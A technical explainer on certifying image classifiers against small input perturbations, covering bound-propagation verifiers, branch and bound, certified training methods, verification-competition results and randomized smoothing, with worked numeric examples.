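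ReLU is harder. If the number z entering it is always positive or always negative, ReLU either leaves z unchanged or returns 0, and the zonotope stays exact. If z can have either sign, the ReLU is called unstable, and no single linear expression describes its output. Suppose z lies in [l, u], with l below zero and u above it. The program then encloses the output between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u / (u − l).

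The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the origin. A new unknown, used only for this ReLU, covers the gap between them.

Widening x2 to [−1.5, 1.5] makes both ReLUs in the worked network unstable. Each now receives a number in [−1, 3], so λ is 0.75. IBP gives both hidden values the range [0, 3], and its lower bound on A − C is still −0.5. The zonotope's lower lines give

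A − C ≥ 0.75 (x1 + x2) + 0.75 (x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 1.5 x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0.25.

The true minimum is 0.5, so the zonotope has lost some precision but still excludes C. It also excludes B, with a margin bound of 0.625. This is looser than the bound of 1 from folded IBP, because the lower line allows h2 to be as low as −0.75, although ReLU never returns a negative number. A zonotope can thus be looser than IBP for a single value but much tighter for combinations of values.

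This method requires a lot of computation. A CIFAR-10 image starts with 3,072 unknowns, one for each number in it, and every unstable ReLU adds another. The program has to carry all of them through each affine step, which can take as much work as thousands of ordinary runs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes two verifiers built on zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT. CORA passes batches of zonotopes through the network on a graphics processor. Two other verifiers, nnenum and NNV, use star sets, which can describe more shapes because they add linear constraints on the unknowns.

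### Linear relaxation

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, also replace each unstable ReLU with a pair of lines, but the lines need not be parallel. The upper line is the same as before, and the lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 0, the lower line is zero, so the bound excludes negative outputs.

To bound a margin, the program works backwards from the scores:

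1. It writes the margin in terms of the last hidden values, which includes the folding step.
2. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the value adds to the margin, and with its upper line if the value subtracts from it.
3. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the inputs.
4. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the function lowest.

On the widened network, no single choice of slopes gives the best lower bound for both rivals. Slopes of 1 turn A − C into 2 x1 − 0.5, which gives the exact bound of 0.5, while slopes of 0 give −0.5, which does not exclude C. For A − B, a slope of 0 gives the exact bound of 1, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5.

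CROWN sets each slope to 1 if the range of z extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the program can stop adjusting at any point. Kaulen and colleagues list other operations that this family of methods can handle, including the sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions and the transformer layers used in language models.

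Backward substitution needs a range for the input to every ReLU, and computing tight ranges requires running the same procedure for each layer in turn. For a network with L layers of n values each, IBP takes about 2Ln² multiplications, while running backward substitution for every layer takes on the order of L²n³. With five layers of 100 values, IBP takes about 100,000 multiplications and backward substitution roughly 25 million. Graphics processors can do much of this work in parallel, which makes the method practical for fairly large networks.

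### Branch and bound

Some true claims remain out of reach whatever slopes the program picks. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1], two hidden values g1 = ReLU(x) and g2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), and two scores:

A = 2 g2 + 0.6 and B = g1.

The margin A − B is 0.6 + 2 g2 − g1. Its lowest value is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so A always scores higher than B. CROWN's slope rule gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin. The best possible slope for g2, 0.25, raises the bound to −0.15, which is still negative and so doesn't certify A. The relaxation replaces each ReLU with a line separately, and the two lines are loosest at different values of x, so together they allow a combination of g1 and g2 that never occurs.

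Branch and bound removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases according to the sign of an unstable ReLU's input. Here the program would split on g1.

| Branch | What the split fixes | Lower bound on A − B |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | g1 = 0 and g2 = 0 | 0.6 |
| x ≥ 0 | g1 = x | 0.1 |

In the second branch, the number entering the other ReLU now lies in [−0.5, 0.5] instead of [−1.5, 0.5]. A slope of 0.5 makes the terms in x cancel and leaves a bound of exactly 0.1. The bounds in both branches are positive and every input belongs to one of the branches, so A is certified. If either bound had not been positive, the program would have split that branch again.

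After enough splits, every ReLU in a branch is fixed as on or off. The margin is then linear on that branch, and linear programming finds its exact minimum, so in principle the search always ends with an answer. But k unstable ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations, more than a billion for k = 30. The method is useful because good bounds settle most branches long before every ReLU is fixed.

Verifiers differ mainly in how they limit the search. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits the input ranges for small problems and the ReLUs for larger ones. Splitting inputs works far better for a network with five inputs than for one that takes images as input. α,β-CROWN uses the conditions of each split when computing its linear bounds and tightens those bounds with further constraints called cutting planes. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU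 states cannot contain a counterexample, it records the combination and skips every later branch that includes it.

Another exact approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programming. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output h, the program adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u a, h ≤ z − l (1 − a).

These constraints force h to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. The solver then minimises the margin, using its own form of branch and bound on the variables. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear relaxation, which is much faster to solve but no longer exact.

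The number of unstable ReLUs depends on how a network computes its scores, not only on what the scores are. The ReluSplitter benchmark takes a network and a claim about it, then rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The margins stay the same, but the claim becomes harder to prove.

### Proofs, counterexamples and unknown results

A verifier returns a proof if it shows that every margin is positive throughout the uncertainty set, a counterexample if it finds an input in the set for which some margin is zero or negative, and "unknown" if it does neither.

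A complete verifier returns a proof or a counterexample for every problem if it has unlimited time. Branch and bound on ReLU networks is complete, and so is mixed-integer programming, at least in exact arithmetic. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. IBP, zonotopes and linear relaxation are incomplete when used without splitting. The difference is smaller with a time limit, because a complete verifier can also run out of time before it settles the label.

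Most practical tools look for a counterexample first, because finding one ends the search. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that does no splitting. It runs projected gradient descent, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. Across the main track of the 2026 competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Most of the counterexamples were therefore easy to find, and the winner's additional methods mattered mainly for proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN alone could prove.

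### How much precision IBP gives up

Gowal and colleagues measured how much an exact solver improves on IBP for networks trained for IBP. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the verified error rate (the share of test images not certified correct) was 55.88% with IBP alone and 49.98% with the solver. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. Each test set has 10,000 images, so the solver certified 590 CIFAR-10 images that IBP had left uncertified, but only 16 digit images.

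These results date from 2018 and apply only to networks trained in this way. The training penalised the worst-case scores computed by IBP, which pushed the weights towards values that kept the computed margins close to the real ones. Gowal and colleagues were surprised by how easily the networks adapted, since earlier results had suggested that good certificates needed more elaborate bounds.

Ordinary training uses only the scores of the images themselves, so it doesn't discourage the cancelling weights that make IBP's ranges too wide. The lower bound on a margin can be far below zero even for an image that the network classifies correctly throughout the set. Folding helps only with the last layer. Exact solvers also have trouble with such networks, because ordinary training doesn't limit the number of unstable ReLUs, and each one is another variable to branch on. Gowal and colleagues cite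 earlier work that trained networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs so that a mixed-integer solver could finish sooner.

### Results from the verification competition

The annual competition gives more recent evidence of which problems verifiers can solve. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the limits within one benchmark should total no more than six hours. Under the scoring rules given earlier, one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. Tools get no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which stops a benchmark with a thousand problems from outweighing one with twenty.

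The requirement to supply a valid counterexample caused problems in 2025 because rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine but fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples whose outputs were within a millionth of a violation. α,β-CROWN won both and, with the tolerance, had the top score on all 16 benchmarks of the main track.

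The table lists its results on eight image-classifier benchmarks from 2025. Three of them (vision transformers, VGG-16 and traffic signs) were in a second track.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 (35.5%) |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 (12.5%) |
| CORA, digits and photographs | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 (15.0%) |
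| MetaRoom, small camera movements | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Digits sheared by a second network | 72 | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 (37.5%) |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 (4.4%) |

In total, the winner left 201 of 1,015 problems (19.8%) undecided. This is not the share of ordinary images that current tools cannot settle, because the problems were harder than a random sample and the tool had 100 seconds for each. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, and removed the images that CROWN alone could prove. For the transformers, the team also removed images that an attack could break, so that row has no counterexamples.

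A verifier can settle most problems even when the classifiers are not robust, because a counterexample also settles a problem. α,β-CROWN settled 85% of the CORA problems, but it proved only 22 labels and found counterexamples for 131. On traffic signs, it settled almost every problem but proved no labels.

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The winner settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. The largest share of undecided problems came from the vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their attention layers multiply uncertain values together and use functions other than ReLU, which may be why their bounds are harder to tighten.

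The tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, far more than the winner. For at least 19 of those 190 problems, α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample, and 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong in the ranking with a tolerance.

The 2026 competition kept the same points but changed how the organisers checked counterexamples. The input now had to lie exactly within the uncertainty set. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a rival tool's proof.

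α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. On CIFAR-100 it left 20% undecided, compared with 35.5% the year before, while on CORA the share barely changed, at 15.6%. The problems probably differed somewhat between the two years, since the number of counterexamples it found for CORA fell from 131 to 127, so the improvement on CIFAR-100 is only a rough measure of progress. The runner-up, Vibecheck, left 21% of the CIFAR-100 problems undecided. Its makers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and combined many of the methods described above.

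A new benchmark in 2026 used six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (4.99%) ended without an answer. The proposer then chose 60 problems for the benchmark, over-representing the slow ones and including 18 that had timed out. The competition's winner settled 38 of the 60.

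The timeouts are frequent enough to obscure which classifier is more robust. Two of the six classifiers were trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and differ only in width. The narrower one had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, and the wider one had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the figures would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

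## How many decisions can be certified, and does training help?

If a network has had only ordinary training, a verifier may be unable to certify any of its correct labels. Gowal and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, and it classified 83.34% of the test images correctly. When they attacked it with pixel changes of up to ε = 8/255, it misclassified every image, so even a perfect verifier would have given it a certified accuracy of zero. Networks trained on their own score ranges do much better, and the best now reach a certified accuracy of roughly 35% to 40% on the same test, but they misclassify many more unaltered images.

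### Training on worst-case scores

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from what they should be. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. For an input with true label t, it is

loss = ln(1 + the sum of exp(score of k − score of t) over every other class k).

The loss is close to zero when t is far ahead of its rivals, and it keeps growing the further t falls behind.

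Certified training applies the same formula to worst-case scores, which are the lower bound L(t) for the true class and the upper bound U(k) for every rival. Take the ranges A [2, 5], B [1, 3] and C [0.5, 1.5], with true label A. The worst-case scores are 2, 3 and 1.5, so

worst-case loss = ln(1 + e^(3 − 2) + e^(1.5 − 2)) = ln(1 + 2.718 + 0.607) = 1.46.

Suppose the unaltered image's scores are the midpoints of these ranges, 3.5, 2 and 1. Its ordinary loss is only 0.27. The table shows what happens if the ranges of A and B narrow around these midpoints.

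| Range of A | Range of B | Worst-case scores (A, B, C) | Worst-case loss | Is A certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 5] | [1, 3] | 2, 3, 1.5 | 1.46 | No |
| [3, 4] | [1, 3] | 3, 3, 1.5 | 0.80 | No, because A and B could tie |
| [3, 4] | [1.5, 2.5] | 3, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.60 | Yes |

The ordinary loss is 0.27 in all three rows, so ordinary training does not favor narrower ranges. The worst-case loss falls each time the ranges narrow. It is also most sensitive to the bounds that matter most. In the first row, a small decrease in B's upper bound reduces the worst-case loss about four and a half times as much as the same decrease in C's.

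No input in the uncertainty set gives A a lower score, or a rival a higher one, than the worst-case scores do, so none can have a higher loss. If the worst-case loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the label is certified, because every exponential in the sum must then be less than 1.

### Why the change is gradual

Gowal and colleagues combined the two losses:

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.

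They started with κ (kappa) at 1, so only the ordinary loss counted, and gradually reduced it to 1/2. Over the same training run, they raised ε from zero to its full value. At ε = 0, the ranges have no width and the two losses are equal.

Starting at full strength would be risky because an untrained network's ranges can be very wide. If every rival's upper bound is 50 above the true class's lower bound in a ten-class problem, the worst-case loss is about 52. A network that gave all ten classes the same score for every image would have a loss of only 2.3, so the quickest way to reduce the loss might be to ignore the image. Gowal and colleagues found that the gradual increase in ε was necessary, and that the gradual change in κ led to higher accuracy on unaltered images.

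The final ε in training can be larger than the ε used in testing. For example, their best network for handwritten digits at a test ε of 0.3 was trained with a final ε of 0.4.

IBP is fast enough to run at every training step. For a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and two minutes with an earlier method based on tighter bounds.

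In 2018 this approach lowered the best verified error for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%, raising certified accuracy to 32.04%. Gowal and colleagues also trained what they believed was the first network with a meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 the network's verified error was 93.87%, which is a weak guarantee but better than the 99.9% error expected from random guessing.

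### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The 2018 CIFAR-10 network classified 49.49% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.34% after ordinary training. On the shrunken ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 51.16% to 15.96%.

Robustness accounts for some of this loss, because a robust network can't rely on details that a small change would erase. But adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging images an attack can find, produces robustness with a much smaller loss of accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares two networks with the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The adversarially trained network classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly and withstood AutoAttack on 41.99%. The other, trained partly on IBP bounds, scored only 53.69% and 36.69%, but a verifier could certify 35.84% of its labels. The verifier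 certified none of the first ten images for the adversarially trained network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Much of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from making robustness provable. Training on IBP's ranges penalises weights whose effects cancel out, even when those weights would help the network tell classes apart.

Training on tighter bounds has usually given worse results than training on IBP's looser ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to IBP's loss changing relatively smoothly as the weights change, which makes it easier to minimise.

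### Combining attacks with bounds

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it may miss the worst input. IBP gives an upper bound. Most recent methods train on a loss between the two, with a weight α that sets how much the IBP bound counts.

In the running example, suppose an attack finds an input with scores A 3.5, B 2.5 and C 1. The loss on that input is 0.37, and the IBP loss is 1.46. MTL-IBP, a method from 2024, averages the two losses, which gives 0.92 for α = 0.5. The related method CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss. A's margin over B is 1 on the attacked input and −1 under IBP, which averages to 0. A's margin over C averages 1.5, and the resulting loss is 0.80.

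SABR, from 2023, runs IBP only on a small box around the input that the attack found. This box is only part of the uncertainty set, so the resulting ranges are narrower but not sound for the whole set.

The combined loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because they depend only on sound bounds that a verifier computes for the network after training.

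The best weight for IBP depends on ε. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used a weight of α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. The smaller weight leaves the network's bounds fairly loose, so more images need a stronger verifier to be certified. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that, for the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of test images, while a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the two figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

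### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are accurate and hard to attack, so two recent methods use them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs or internal values. In both methods, the teacher has the same architecture as the student and stays fixed while the student trains.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that compares the teacher's and student's features, the values that enter the last layer. The term grows with the squared difference between the teacher's features for the unaltered image and the student's features for the attacked one. It also takes into account, again with weight α, the distance from the teacher's value for each feature to the further end of the student's IBP range.

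For each test, De Palma trained six networks with the teacher and six without. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the teacher raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the difference in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the first 500 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

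AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its features. The student sees the attacked image and the teacher sees the unaltered one. The matching loss has weight 1 − α, and the ordinary IBP loss has weight α. Matching probabilities gives the student a finite target margin. If the teacher assigns 90% to A and 9% to B, that margin is ln(90/9), about 2.3. Cross-entropy with a single correct label keeps falling as the margin grows, which may make training less smooth.

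In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the same paper reports certified accuracy of 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. The gap probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, because De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.60% and the paper acknowledges that more tuning could help CC-Dist.

### Current results

The table lists the highest certified accuracies from these three papers. A second row is included where another network had better ordinary accuracy and only slightly lower certified accuracy. "Retuned" marks an older method for which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* searched for better settings. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

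| Dataset | ε | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | α,β-CROWN |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% | α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | α,β-CROWN |
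| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SABR, retuned | 56.06% | 34.26% | α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-Dist, average of six | 43.86% | 27.61% | OVAL |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist, average of six | 28.62% | 14.12% | OVAL |

Two other networks do better on certified accuracy alone. A classifier in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. An older design called SortNet reached 40.39% at 8/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%. Its architecture prevents any score from changing by more than ε, so a margin above 2ε is enough to certify a label. SortNet's advantage is specific to 8/255, since its certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 56.94%.

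Since 2018, certified accuracy on the shrunken ImageNet photographs has more than doubled, from 6.13% to 14.12%, but ReLU networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have gained less than four percentage points.

### Tuning and the ranking of methods

Researchers can usually trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy by changing a method's settings. Most papers report only one or two points on this trade-off, so a new method can appear better because its designers chose a different point or spent longer tuning it.

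*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* compares whole Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network matches or beats it on both accuracies and beats it on at least one. The study examined IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the final scores. For each method and test, an automated search tried 300 combinations of settings. The search used fast, incomplete verifiers to choose promising networks, and α,β-CROWN then checked a selection of them with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

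The older methods improved a good deal. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy rose from 67.60% in an earlier benchmark to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. Part of the improvement came from restoring the gradual change in κ, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. On TinyImageNet, SABR's ordinary accuracy rose from 30.58% to 42.10%, and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 27.42%.

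No method was best in every setting. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, SABR was best for high ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front. The study concludes that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best there when ordinary accuracy matters most, and SABR and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy does. But among the configurations in its tables, plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 35.35%, and SABR has the highest ordinary accuracy. The methods are probably too close to rank at 8/255.

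The results also weaken the case for the newest methods. AD-CERT improves on the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* counts only differences above 0.5 points as significant, because retraining with a different random seed can change results by about that much. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has a higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist and AD-CERT, the two methods that use a teacher. Those two have not had the same automated search, so they might improve too.

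Researchers also commonly choose settings based on results on the test images, which makes the reported accuracies too high. De Palma did this, as did *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* in its main experiments, both to stay comparable with earlier work. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* repeated its CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose settings, the fronts were worse in almost every case, though some of that drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Still, most of the figures in the table above are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

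### Why an input remains uncertified

A correctly classified image can fail certification because a real counterexample exists, because the bounds are too loose, or because the verifier runs out of time. Only a real counterexample shows that the network is not robust on that image.

A verifier can split the uncertainty set into smaller boxes and check each one. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of these boxes at once. If every box passes, the original bound was too loose. If time runs out before every box passes, the image may be robust or may have an undiscovered counterexample.

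The figures from Gowal and colleagues can be broken down in this way for their two IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks.

| Share of test images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 29.84% | 50.51% |
| Classified correctly, but an attack succeeded | 15.25% | 14.72% |
| Neither attacked successfully nor certified | 4.89% | 2.73% |
| Certified by the exact solver but not by IBP | 5.90% | 0.48% |
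| Certified by IBP | 44.12% | 31.56% |

The fourth row measures loose bounds directly. The third row includes both images on which the solver ran out of time and any images whose counterexamples the attack missed. A better verifier could add at most 4.89 percentage points to the certified accuracy at 2/255 and 2.73 at 8/255, and any further improvement would require a different network.

For adversarially trained networks, the balance is reversed. De Palma's teacher network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classified 88.23% of images correctly and withstood AutoAttack on 73.26%, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images tested. AutoAttack found counterexamples for about 15% of all images. Roughly another 72% were neither broken nor certified, because of loose bounds, time limits or counterexamples that AutoAttack missed.

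The distinction also matters when comparing training methods. In the direct comparison at 2/255, AutoAttack failed on 68.38% of images for AD-CERT and 69.97% for CC-Dist. Certified accuracy was 65.20% for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist, which leaves 3.18% and 10.17% of images unresolved. CC-Dist's network could therefore be as robust as AD-CERT's, even though it is harder to certify.

Longer time limits may not resolve many of these cases. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. The study recommends training networks that are quick to verify instead of giving verifiers more time to certify a few extra images.

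## What changes when the ranges are estimated by sampling?

Randomized smoothing certifies labels without analysing a network's layers, so the network can have any size or design. A program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and counts the predicted classes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certified labels this way on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which only smoothing methods had managed at the time. The drawback is that the ranges are estimates that hold with a chosen confidence, and the certificate applies to a new classifier built from the network.

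### The smoothed classifier

The original network is called the base classifier. The program makes a noisy copy of an image by adding to each number in it an independent random value from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The frequency of a class is the probability that the base classifier returns it for a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest frequency.

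The uncertainty set is a ball around the image instead of a box. It contains every image less than a distance R from the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing 1,000 of them by about 8/255 each moves the image a distance of 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of the box used in earlier sections are 0.43 from the original when ε = 2/255 and 1.74 when ε = 8/255. A certificate whose radius is larger than the distance to the corners covers the whole box.

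The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28, while the certified radius is usually below 2. A network trained only on clean images may classify noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

### Certification step by step

No program can compute the frequencies of a large network exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate them as follows:

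1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class, A, as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how many receive label A.
3. From this count it computes a lower bound pA on A's frequency, with a risk α = 0.001 that the bound is too high.
4. It sets the upper bound on every other class's frequency to pB = 1 − pA.
5. If pA is above 0.5, it returns A and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

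The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ / 2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, Φ(0.84) is 0.80, so Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, and frequencies below 0.5 give negative values. When pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA).

The program needs separate samples because the most common class in a sample tends to be overrepresented by chance. If ten classes all had a frequency of 10%, the most common class among 100 copies would typically appear 14 or 15 times, and a bound computed from that count would exceed the true 10% too often. A poor choice in the first step doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a class with a frequency below 50% will rarely pass the test on new samples.

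The Clopper-Pearson method sets the lower bound at the frequency for which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. If 80,400 of 100,000 copies receive label A, the bound is about 0.80, but with 804 of 1,000 copies it is only 0.76. The method is called exact because the risk that the bound is too high never exceeds α. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals can overstate robustness for small samples and for frequencies near 0 or 1. Clopper-Pearson bounds are slightly looser than necessary, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes a randomized version that removes the excess.

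### Why the formula holds

Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by the same distance in the same direction. How much more or less likely an image becomes as a noisy copy depends only on its position along the direction of movement. The probability of A therefore falls the most if the base classifier returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, and the copies move towards the other side.

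For A to have frequency pA at the original input, this boundary must lie σ Φ⁻¹(pA) ahead of it. After the move it is closer by d, so A's frequency is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

By the same argument, the frequency of any rival is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ).

A stays ahead as long as Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). Because Φ is increasing, this is equivalent to Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ, and solving for d gives d < R. The formula therefore applies the separation test to frequencies, with the ranges widened to allow for sampling error and movement of the input.

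For example, with σ = 0.5 and bounds of 0.80 and 0.20, a move of 0.2 could lower A's frequency to 0.67 and raise B's to 0.33. A move of 0.42 could bring both to 0.5.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be certified without further information, because for any larger change to the input, some base classifier fits the same bounds and leads to a different label.

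Real networks are rarely that bad, so their smoothed labels may hold well beyond the certified radius. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) derive larger radii for networks whose outputs change slowly with the input. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy calculated from these radii was closer to the accuracy they measured under attack. But they could only estimate how fast the outputs change near each image, so the larger radii are not certificates.

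### Three cases

The following cases all use σ = 0.5.

| Bounds on the frequencies | Radius from the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A at least 0.80, B at most 0.20 | 0.25 × (0.842 + 0.842) = 0.42 | A, certified within 0.42 |
| A in [0.42, 0.50], B in [0.38, 0.46] | 0.25 × (−0.202 + 0.100) = −0.03 | Abstain |
| A at least 0.45, every rival at most 0.30 | 0.25 × (−0.126 + 0.524) = 0.10 | A, certified within 0.10 |

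In the second case, the ranges overlap between 0.42 and 0.46. Either class could be the more frequent one, so the program cannot even determine the smoothed classifier's label for the original image.

In the third case, A has less than half of the copies, but no rival has more than 30%. The shortcut pB = 1 − pA treats every copy not labelled A as if it went to a single rival, so B's upper bound would be 0.55 and the program would abstain.

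The shortcut also relies on the frequencies adding up to one, which they don't if the classifier returns several labels for each image. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) extends smoothing to photographs with several true labels by bounding each label's frequency separately. It guarantees a minimum number of true labels among those returned. On one photograph collection, with three labels returned and a radius of 0.5, the guarantee covered 66.4% of the true labels, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method adapted to the task.

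### How many samples are needed

More samples always reduce the overlap caused by sampling, unlike the overlap caused by the loose bounds in earlier sections. The width of a range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so separating two classes whose frequencies are half as far apart takes about four times as many samples.

If the true frequencies of A and B in the second case are 46% and 42%, their ranges should separate after several thousand samples. Certification would still achieve little, because the radius would be only 0.025 even with exact frequencies.

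Certifying a large radius takes many samples, even when the base classifier gives every noisy copy the same label. In that case, the lower bound is α^(1/n) for n samples, which limits the radius.

| Samples | Highest possible pA | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
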